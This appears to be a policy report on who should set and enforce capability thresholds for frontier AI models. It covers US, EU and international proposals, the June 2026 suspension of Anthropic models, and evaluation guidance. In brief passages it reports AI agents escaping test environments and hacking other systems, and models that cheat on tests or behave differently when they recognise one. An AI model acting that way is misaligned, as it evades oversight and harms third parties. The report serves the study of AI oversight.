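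The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, because these centres don't depend on the developers for money. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. The federation also wants the government to publish criteria for trusted partners, because outsiders can't currently tell why one company gets early access and another doesn't.

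Much of the civilian expertise is in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI evaluates frontier models before release, helps develop standards and studies the abilities of foreign models. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards but doesn't regulate anyone. CAISI's evaluators can therefore find a danger but have no authority to stop the release. Thomas would make CAISI's testing staff the core of a new supervising agency and leave the standards work where it is.

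The Commerce Department has had more influence in practice than a voluntary arrangement suggests. According to Axios, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to partners the government had vetted, and released it to the public in July after negotiations and testing with the department. Developers have good reason to volunteer when they know the government can block a model by other means.

### The Accord and the bills in Congress

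On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The accord has four layers of control, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

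The Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, saw it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

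*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the administration and the companies agreed in December. By December 31, each company must have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

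The Accord's "minimum internal standards" are internal, so each company may still set its own thresholds. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A common threshold could come out of those meetings, but the Accord doesn't require one.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stricter state laws.

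| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Federal requirement | No binding safety standards | Approval before an advanced model's release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

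The SAFE AI Act would move the most decisions from companies to government. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which matters because several of the past year's incidents happened inside companies. The government could also limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

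The bill is still a discussion draft, with one Republican among its backers. Its emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in March 2027, those provisions would begin in September 2028. Eighteen months before the draft appeared, OpenAI's o3 was only a few weeks old, so tests written into the law could be outdated by the time they applied. A law could reduce this problem by leaving the tests and thresholds to the regulator, which could revise them without returning to Congress.

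Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Even so, a written licensing law would make a considerable practical difference. It would normally give a developer who is refused a licence the reasons for the refusal and a court to appeal to, and give the public a record of who decided what.

### What the European Commission can enforce

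The European Union has the broadest powers already in force. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or to its source code.

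The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, far more than the $1 million limit in California's law. The prospect of losing the European market would probably worry a large company more than either fine.

These are enforcement powers, however, and the Commission still has no capability threshold of its own to apply. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but that figure determines which developers have extra duties, not when a model is too dangerous to release. Under the Code of Practice, each company still defines its own risk tiers. The Commission can tell a developer that its assessment was inadequate, but the developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before launching a model.

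The first serious trial of these powers may be close. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission could do nothing about an AI agent that broke into someone's computers during an experiment, though it could still fine a company for poor paperwork on a chatbot that behaved well in public.

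### The withdrawal of 12 June 2026

One government's decision can affect AI users everywhere. On June 12, only days after the public release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for anyone who wasn't an American national. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) reports that the administration used export controls, which limit the technology that may go to foreigners. Anthropic then withdrew both models worldwide, including for Americans, probably because a company can't quickly establish every user's nationality.

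Anthropic negotiated for about two and a half weeks, with what Axios called "no established rules, protocol or playbook", and restored the models on July 1. The government had acted faster than any company under its own framework or any international committee could have. If the models were too dangerous, that speed may have prevented harm. But the order didn't apply a published threshold, so nobody outside the talks could tell what was wrong with the models or what would make them acceptable again. Thomas concluded that neither the developers nor, apparently, the government thought this improvised approach was working. Hassabis called the episode a wake-up call and used it to argue for a standards body.

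European officials objected to the order and to how little they could do about it. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Euronews, 2026). He called the danger a "shared challenge, not one confined to a single jurisdiction or company" (The Decoder, 2026, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, appealed for cooperation and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

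After the order, politicians who agree on little else called for European sovereignty in AI. They included Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party in France, Jordan Bardella of France's far-right National Rally, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a significant step towards making it normal for governments to cut off access to foreign services. European experts also called it a wake-up call, though The Decoder found that they disagreed about what Europe should do next.

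The Commission ended up negotiating with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) observed that the EU had to go to the government that could switch the models off rather than the company that made them. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was among those that had lost access. It helps defend European networks against the kind of attack that a strong cyber model makes easier.

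The Commission's new powers would not have changed this, even if they had come into force two months earlier. The AI Act lets the Commission keep a model out of Europe, but it doesn't let the Commission make an American company supply one that the American government has forbidden it to export. So Europe can be stricter than Washington about models released in Europe, but it can't be more permissive, and it has no formal role in deciding whether Washington's reasons are good.

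### Accountability at home and abroad

A national regulator is clearly more accountable than an industry body to the people who live under it. Legislators can question its officials, and courts can overturn its decisions. Voters can eventually replace the government that appointed the officials, but they can't vote out the board of the Standards Authority. These checks work poorly when the threshold is classified or the government settles a case in private talks, as it did in June, though a law could require published reasons.

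Thomas argues that too much political control is also a danger. An American president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a federal threshold might tighten or loosen with each election. Thomas would have the industry body's board members serve staggered terms of more than four years, and would let only the board remove them. This would protect the body's threshold from a hostile president, whether or not the threshold was sound. To limit the damage from a bad threshold, he would give a government supervisor the power to approve or replace the rules. This is a reasonable division of labour, because experts would write the test and someone accountable to voters would have the final say.

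Neither arrangement does much for people in other countries. Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them or sit on the board. American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if the US version had passed. He defends this as normal, pointing out that foreign companies list shares on American stock exchanges under rules they did not help write. He also doubts that Congress would ever let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of an Anthropic model, and he is surely right.

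The comparison with stock exchanges works better for foreign companies than for the foreign public. A company that dislikes New York's rules can list its shares in London, but a hospital in Kenya can't choose which regulator decides whether the next frontier model is safe, even though a criminal could use that model against it. The EU has a market large enough to influence developers. Most countries have neither a market that large nor a leading developer, so they would have little say whether Washington or Brussels wrote the standard.

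Supporters of a US-led body don't intend it to stay purely American. Hassabis hopes it will be a starting point for shared international standards. Thomas's long-term solution, taken from a Google white paper, is for each country to test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. But a European regulator could hardly accept an American approval without first agreeing with the Americans on what the test should measure and what counts as failing.

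## Why agree on a standard between countries?

An international standard could cover test methods, thresholds, or consequences. Methods are how to run a test, such as how many novices take part in a biology trial and how long they get. Thresholds define which results are too dangerous. Consequences are what governments commit to do when a model crosses a threshold, perhaps requiring safeguards or blocking the release. Two governments could run identical trials but disagree about whether a 30-point increase in novices' success is tolerable, or they could agree that it isn't and still not act.

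Advocates differ on how much international agreement they want. The OECD site's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* is mainly about methods. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), includes a proposal for international "red lines", on the grounds that industry alone shouldn't define what is safe. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission went further in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked governments to coordinate common standards, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

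### Harm abroad, decisions at home

One argument for an international standard is that companies in one country can release models that hurt people in another. Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of a hacking operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model with custom tools built around it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI. Laws in the targets' countries could do little about which models were sold elsewhere.

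Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the same point, though no attack took place. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* observes that no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model generally, so the public's safety depended on the company's choice. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international safety report, found it deeply concerning that companies and not regulators were deciding how to handle such risks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access, and the European Central Bank called in the risk officers of eurozone lenders, ORF Middle East reported. Anthropic extended access in June to 150 more organisations in fifteen countries, as Csernatoni and Pawlak note, about two months after the American launch partners got it.

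The argument for common rules applies to only a short list of harms. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice in Portuguese mostly hurts people who speak Portuguese, and their governments can deal with it. Countries can also reduce some cross-border harm by themselves, with basic defences such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing. RUSI worries that the attention paid to frontier models distracts from these defences. But they don't protect against a pathogen, and a country can't repair foreign software that its hospitals depend on.

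The next step is the moral claim that people who bear a risk should have some say in how much of it is acceptable. Defenders of national control can answer that elected governments already speak for the public. The America First Policy Institute takes roughly this view of the US testing order of June 2026, arguing that early access lets the government safeguard the American people, economy and critical infrastructure.

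Voters elect a government to put their interests first, which is why foreigners can't rely on it to protect theirs. Suppose a release would bring $60 billion in benefits, $40 billion of them in the developer's home country. The expected damage is $90 billion worldwide, $30 billion of it at home. Even an honest and competent government would approve the release if it counted only its own citizens, because they would gain $10 billion. The world as a whole would lose $30 billion, and people outside the home country would lose $40 billion.

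*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) argues that the geopolitical benefits of rapid AI development make adequate governance less likely without international cooperation. A company's home government can also change its policy unpredictably. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls Washington's changeable approach bad for security and points out that regulators need information about what models can do.

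Still, countries that have a say shouldn't each have a veto. If they did, the most fearful government would decide for the rest, and people abroad would lose the $20 billion in benefits from the release in the example. A government's signature also doesn't always mean that its people consent. Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call, and voters there can't replace their rulers. The moral argument supports only an agreed minimum, published reasons, and a way for affected countries to object.

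### Caution as a collective problem

Another argument, much of which comes from developers themselves, is that each developer's caution depends on its rivals'. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Amanda Askell and colleagues' definition of a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, but each party believes it will do better by defecting.

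Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a risky model and can either release it now or wait for better safeguards. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| Invented example | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A releases at once | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Company A earns $2 billion more by releasing immediately than by waiting, whatever company B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release immediately and earn $4 billion each, although they would have earned $8 billion each if both had waited. Agreeing on a threshold doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty of more than $2 billion for early release makes waiting the better choice for each company, whatever the other does.

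Anthropic cites a "collective action problem" in its policy to explain why it no longer promises to meet its strictest standards on its own. Google calls the safety and security of frontier models "a global public good", and OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals uses similar reasoning. These statements are convenient for companies that would like to promise less, but they are probably true. A company that makes them has little ground for opposing a rule that also binds its rivals.

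Some developers may face a less severe version of the problem. If releasing first earned A only $7 billion, perhaps because some of its staff would resign, A would prefer to wait as long as it trusted B to wait too. A would then need reassurance more than a threat of punishment. Anthropic's policy partly fits this case because some of its commitments apply only when the company is confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. Anthropic also expects that developers under a credible shared regime would stop treating one another as potential thieves of model weights, which would make security cheaper.

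Companies need to be able to check one another to be reassured, and at present they mostly can't. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) argues that when nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company with weak criteria can claim commitments similar to its competitors'. Stricter companies then face pressure to weaken their own criteria. A shared measuring procedure would expose the difference even if nobody could punish companies with weak criteria.

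*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to quantify the race between AI laboratories. In its model, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what every laboratory hopes to gain, but the commercial prize depends on who arrives first. Three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period, when AI progress is very rapid, in 18 months, whereas under a common rule it would take 69 months. The White House Accord changes nothing in the model because each company can still choose how much of its effort to put into research.

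These results come from a calibrated model, and the calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, so the figure of 69 is not reliable enough to plan around. But the mechanism is plausible. The delay comes from a rule that limits what laboratories do, whereas a rule that only made them use the same tests would resemble the Accord.

A single government could apply such a rule if all the serious competitors were under its jurisdiction. Most of the leading developers are American, so Congress could do much of this without a treaty, but developers elsewhere are catching up. RUSI reports that some open-weight models are approaching the frontier on cyber benchmarks, although closed models still have the most advanced exploitation skills. An American rule would then slow American companies while others caught up, and every affected company would complain to Congress.

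August (2026), who audits AI systems, draws a different conclusion in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*. August thinks no company or country can risk stopping first, and proposes measures that any country can adopt by itself: registration of frontier models before deployment, incident reports on a fixed legal deadline, and audits that cover testing environments. None of these measures requires anyone to slow down. The proposal is attractive because it needs no negotiation and would give the public far more information. But it would leave the payoffs in the table unchanged, except where publicity embarrasses a company into waiting.

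### Repeated tests and lenient regimes

Separate national criteria also cost money. The Next Web expects other governments to impose their own requirements if Washington can't show that it oversees the models developed on its soil, which would fragment the market. If a biology trial cost $3 million and ten countries each required their own, a developer would pay $30 million per model. One shared trial, with a $100,000 review in each country, would cost $4 million. *A five-step roadmap* adds that standardised tests could help new companies enter the market, since such costs burden them most.

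Developers that sell their models publicly have less reason to move to the country with the mildest rules. The EU's rules apply to any model offered in Europe, wherever its developer has its headquarters, so moving wouldn't avoid them. Moving could help a company that wants to develop a dangerous model and use it internally, because such a model may never enter a strict country's market. Open weights are a harder case because if one country allows their release, people everywhere can copy them, and as Just Security points out, nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

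RUSI finds that the lack of a shared standard also hurts developers. Each company has to negotiate with its government alone, and a company that the government has just labelled a supply-chain risk, as Washington labelled Anthropic, has little leverage to refuse a request. A shared standard wouldn't end the pressure, but it would give the company a rule to cite when refusing a request. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly warns that governments can use risk measures as political leverage over industry. International rules are also open to political use, because a powerful country could press for thresholds that suit its own companies.

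### Countries that cannot test for themselves

More than 150 of the UN's 193 members have no testing institute, even if all 27 EU members are counted as having one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that together they could preserve some technological independence. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) draws a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises.

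A country without its own testers can read what the British and American institutes publish for free, and for many purposes that is enough. But foreign testers choose their questions with their own governments in mind, and the US threshold for cyber ability is classified. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the American testing centre, CAISI, isn't independent of industry influence, and calls for a research capacity that also covers concerns such as privacy. Foreign testers may also miss local problems. For example, a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili, and an institute in London may not think to test it.

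The September call asks that countries in all regions have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. Training people is one way to provide this. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), a Dutch policy brief, suggests that Europe share its auditing skills with countries that want to govern AI systems for themselves. An agreement could also entitle every member to the results of a common test. Members without laboratories would still depend on foreign testers, but they would know what the testers had promised to measure and could complain if the testers didn't measure it.

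### A floor with room above it

None of this helps if the agreed standard is worse than the criteria it replaces. Every government has to accept the wording, so the most reluctant one has a great deal of power over it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers safety thresholds suitable for the like-minded countries that signed the Seoul Declaration of 2024, because thresholds reflect values and willingness to accept risk. For a group that also includes China, it suggests more basic standards, such as plans for responding to incidents.

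Anterola and colleagues have the best answer to the fear of a weak compromise. They propose a common floor, which is a minimum threshold and measuring procedure that all developers share but may make stricter for themselves. A developer must then act at its own threshold or the floor, whichever is stricter. The thresholds in the table are the number of percentage points by which novices' success rate at a dangerous task must rise before a developer has to act.

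| Invented example | Own threshold | With a floor of 25 | With a floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Developer B | 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Developer C | None | 25 | 50 |

Suppose a model raises success by 30 points. Without a floor, only A must act. With a floor of 25, all three developers must act. With a floor of 50, still only A must act, so the negotiators have achieved very little, but they haven't weakened any developer's obligations.

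An agreed standard could still lead developer A to become less strict in practice. Once an official certificate exists at 50, customers and ministers may treat it as proof of safety, and A may question the expense of being stricter. If A relaxes its own threshold to 50, no developer's criteria will catch the model with a 30-point effect, and the public will be worse off than before the agreement. A could have relaxed its threshold without an agreement, though, and the agreement at least stops it from going past 50. An agreed standard would therefore probably protect the public at least as well as the present arrangement, though this isn't guaranteed. Requiring developers to publish their own thresholds next to the common one would let people see when a developer relaxed its threshold.

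Governments need the freedom to be stricter than the agreed standard, and whether they have it depends on what they agree to recognize. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results from another under agreed rules. If France accepts an American laboratory's finding that a model raises success at a harmful task by 30 points, it can still apply a French threshold of 25 and refuse the model. If France has promised to accept the American approval itself, it can't refuse the model. Recognizing only the test results saves most of the cost of repeated trials and leaves the decision to France.

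### Slow negotiations and shared mistakes

International bodies work slowly compared with AI developers. The main standards bodies, ISO and IEC, typically revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. ChatGPT didn't exist five years before Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July 2026 meeting of the International Network, a group of government institutes. The network took about two years to complete its first guidance on best practice, which isn't binding.

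*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* describes a trade-off between responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise in setting international standards. A small group of aligned countries can move faster than a group that includes every country, but it has less legitimacy. Negotiators can reduce the trade-off by putting only the harm and the threshold in the agreement and letting technical staff replace tests as they become outdated. A definition such as "meaningful help for a novice who wants to grow a pathogen" will probably stay useful longer than any set of test questions. The technical staff would then hold considerable power, since a new test can make an old threshold much easier or harder to reach.

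Companies can certainly revise their criteria faster, but they don't always do so. OpenAI's thresholds were 17 months old in September.

A common test's errors also affect every country that relies on it. Suppose five countries run separate tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model, and the errors are independent. All five would miss it only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵), compared with 20% if they shared one test. Real tests have similar blind spots, so the actual difference would be smaller, but the repetition that developers complain about does add some safety. It also produces more false alarms: if each test wrongly flags a safe model 5% of the time, at least one of the five will flag it 23% of the time.

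Countries could get much of both benefits by agreeing on a minimum test and letting each institute add its own tests. The institutes could also publish their disagreements, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks embedded evaluators to do. Developers have far more reason to train for a test that gives access to twenty markets than for one that gives access to a single market. Extra national tests, if kept secret, would make training for the common test less useful.

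The certificate may mislead people. The hackers of late 2025 had built their own tools around a public model, so a certificate for the model alone would have covered only part of what they used. At a meeting of the International Network in San Diego, participants agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but the AI Security Institute reported that there was no settled way to do this. Until there is one, a certificate ought to state which tools the testers used and which they didn't try. This would be more accurate than a simple pass, though less reassuring to a minister.

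### Methods, thresholds and consequences

These arguments support agreement on methods more strongly than the other two kinds of agreement. Shared methods save money, give countries without laboratories something to rely on and make developers' claims comparable, without requiring any government to give up a decision. The remaining disagreements are mostly technical. In San Diego, for example, participants couldn't agree on how flexible a template for evaluators' reports should be. But shared methods do little to change the incentives of a company that would still earn more by releasing first.

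The case for agreeing on thresholds is good but narrower. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much risk people should accept, so the argument about having a say applies most strongly here. For the same reason, governments can reasonably disagree. A country whose hospitals run old software has more to fear from a model that finds software flaws than a country whose hospitals have replaced theirs. A common floor allows for such differences, but it is feasible only where the criteria already overlap. Anterola and colleagues think that OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks and Google's threshold describe roughly the same harm, which makes a common floor feasible. They think harmonisation at OpenAI's Critical level is out of reach for now because neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent.

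The collective-action argument depends most on consequences, which are also the hardest part to secure because states want these capabilities for themselves. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* predicts that international guardrails will have limited effect while the main cyber powers are unwilling to let anyone meaningfully constrain their AI. RUSI mentions reports that American forces used AI models in the operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A government with such uses in mind won't readily sign a rule that could halt the development of its best model.

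A government that wants a strong cyber model for its own agencies might still sign a rule about public release, because it does not want criminals to use one. Agreement on biology should be even easier, because a state that wanted a biological weapon could hire experts and would gain nothing from a chatbot that teaches novices. These rules would not limit a state's own use of AI, which is a serious omission, but they would cover the misuse that developers' release decisions affect most directly.

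The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were both missing from the September call. The governments with the most to give up therefore haven't yet endorsed even a general statement. The call proposes only that states meet when a model crosses a threshold, and each state would presumably still make its own decisions. Under such a rule, Washington could still have cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, but it would have had to meet with the governments whose agencies had lost access.

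## What have governments agreed on evaluation so far?

Governments have agreed mainly on methods. The International Network has published principles for evaluators and a guide to one kind of test. National leaders also signed two declarations: the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. None of the four texts is a treaty or sets a penalty for signatories that ignore it.

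| Text | Methods | Thresholds | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego principles (meeting of December 2025) | Eight general principles | None | None |
| Best-practice guide (July 2026) | Detailed advice on automated tests | None | None |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | Asks governments to coordinate common standards | Assumes that thresholds will exist, but sets none | Asks UN members to explore a body that would convene states |
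| Paris Call (November 2026) | Promises a common framework and a standard format for results | None | Developers promise to be able to shut down models they control |

In Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, but two and a half years later, none of these texts contains such a threshold.

### The network's joint tests and new name

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no authority over developers, and its members can ignore its advice.

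The members started by testing models together, which is a good way to check whether two laboratories are really running the same test. In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released that summer. Singapore led a larger exercise in February 2025 to see how well safeguards work in different languages. Testers from nine members gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

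Both people and a language model graded the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the automated grades didn't always match the human ones. Such mismatches can reverse a result. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of prompts in both English and Swahili, but the automated grader detects 90% of the harmful answers in English and only 50% in Swahili. The measured rates will be 9% in English and 5% in Swahili, so the model will look safer in Swahili.

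Later in 2025 the members tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cyberattacks. The testers were more interested in problems with the tests than in the models' scores. This was sensible for a new field, but the joint exercises were therefore never intended to help a government decide whether a new model was ready for release.

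The network took its present name in December 2025, replacing "Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". The new name fits the members' shared work of measuring models. Each government decides for itself how to act on the results. This narrower purpose probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to stay in the group.

### What the members agreed in San Diego

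Members met in San Diego that month, alongside a large AI research conference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) coordinates the network in 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points the members agree on.

Most of the practices governments have agreed on concern honesty and care. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and explain their methods and choices well enough for others to repeat the work. They should report each test separately, including what they did to draw out the model's abilities. They should also state how uncertain the results are, check for errors even when money is short, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists.

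The other points affect what a result means. Evaluators should choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use, depending on the purpose of the test. They should try to make results hold outside the laboratory and take different languages and cultures into account. The joint exercise in ten languages supports this last point.

Few evaluators would object to any of this, but developers have not always done it. Their 2025 reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were all weak on elicitation conditions, which the San Diego principles would have required them to explain.

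The participants didn't settle the more basic question of whether evaluations should use a risk model, which is a theory of how the ability being measured could lead to harm in the real world. Some outside evaluators start from one, while others only measure performance on public benchmarks. Governments can share a benchmark without a risk model, but they need one to set a sensible threshold. They can't tell whether 70% on a set of virology questions is too high without some idea of what a person could do with an AI model that scores 70%.

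Three national institutes have since written about the open questions, the AI Security Institute reported after the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. Canada's argued for being as open as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous details, such as biological datasets and ways to defeat safeguards.

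The French institute recommends that evaluators who are short of time, money or access first establish which decision the test will inform and which results would change it. They can then run quick tests and go deeper only if these reveal something. An evaluator who follows this advice has to name something close to a threshold before testing, which OpenAI didn't do in its report on o3. But each evaluator would still choose its own threshold.

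### The guide of July 2026

The network's first guide to best practice is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, completed in July 2026. It is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, and builds on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

In an automated evaluation, software, often another language model, grades the model's answers. The guide covers multiple-choice and open-ended tests. It assumes that the evaluator is using a test somebody else has built.

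The members left a great deal out:

- tests of AI agents, including long tasks with software tools
- trials of how much a model helps people
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- tests of what a model tends to do
- assessments that need a specialist's judgement
- the interpretation of results

The members have agreed on how to run the cheapest tests, but not yet on how to run the ones that matter most near a threshold. The guide doesn't cover the UK institute's cyber ranges or a laboratory trial with novices. Many of its practices also apply to agents, and it refers readers to other publications for most of the subjects it leaves out. Starting with automated tests is practical because a new evaluator will probably run them first, and countries without much testing experience need the help most.

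The advice itself is good, particularly on elicitation. Evaluators often try many prompts to find one that brings out a model's ability. If they then report the score from the same questions they used to choose the prompt, the score may be due to luck. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

Suppose a model guesses on 100 questions with two possible answers each, so its true success rate is 50%. An evaluator who tries 20 different prompts and reports the best score will get about 59% on average, even though none of the prompts helped. On new questions, the winning prompt would score about 50%.

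The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. Evaluators look closely at a handful, use 70–80% to adjust their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Dividing a short test this way makes the final score less precise. If only 25 of 100 questions are left for the final score, the typical error from chance alone is 10 percentage points, compared with 5 when all 100 are used. The guide describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and puts more weight on the number of questions in each set.

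Other recommendations address the discrepancies that made company scores hard to compare. Evaluators should record how many attempts the model had, how much reasoning it could do, and whether its safeguards were on. They should also record which company's servers ran the model, because the same model can perform worse on one service than on another. They should keep all of the model's answers and the grader's decisions, since an average score can hide a broken test.

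The network also warns that a model may cheat, for instance by finding the answers online, or may behave differently when a question looks like part of a test. Evaluators should report any sign that the model recognised the test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The members offer no method for measuring this hidden awareness and consider it an open research problem.

The guide lets developers choose how many attempts to use in calculating a test score, provided that the number suits the test's purpose and the report explains the calculation. Under the guide, Google DeepMind could therefore have reported either of its two very different scores on the same AI research test. This flexibility is right for a guide that covers many purposes, but a threshold would need a stricter rule, because a developer could otherwise choose the calculation that kept its model below it.

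The guide contains no capability threshold, so governments that accept the same score could still disagree about whether to allow a release.

The guide could acquire some legal importance in Europe. It notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to show that a result is sound, holds outside the test, and can be reproduced by others. The Commission needs a way to judge whether a developer has done this, and a guide that the EU helped write is an obvious choice, though the Commission is not obliged to use it.

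The members plan to work next on methods for evaluating agents. This is more urgent than another guide to question sets, because agents carried out the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed this year. If the work takes as long as the first guide did, developers may replace the models that prompted it before the members agree on methods.

### The Call for Control

The September declaration is more ambitious than anything the network has published, but much less precise. The leaders who signed it cite AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained access to real systems without permission. They insist AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and make demands of companies, governments and UN members.

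The signatories want companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They also want qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. But a company can't make testing mandatory for its competitors. That would require a law, and no signatory promises to pass one.

The leaders also ask governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They ask UN members only to "explore" the idea of an international institution, and they don't name a capability threshold at which it would convene states or propose who should choose one.

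The call is therefore a request rather than a commitment. A signatory that did nothing for a year would not have broken any promise in the text, though its inaction might be embarrassing. The call's main use is political, because leaders who have publicly asked for common standards and independent testing will find it harder to oppose a concrete proposal for them later.

The list of signatories that the President of the Republic of Finland published on September 21 has 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Türkiye.

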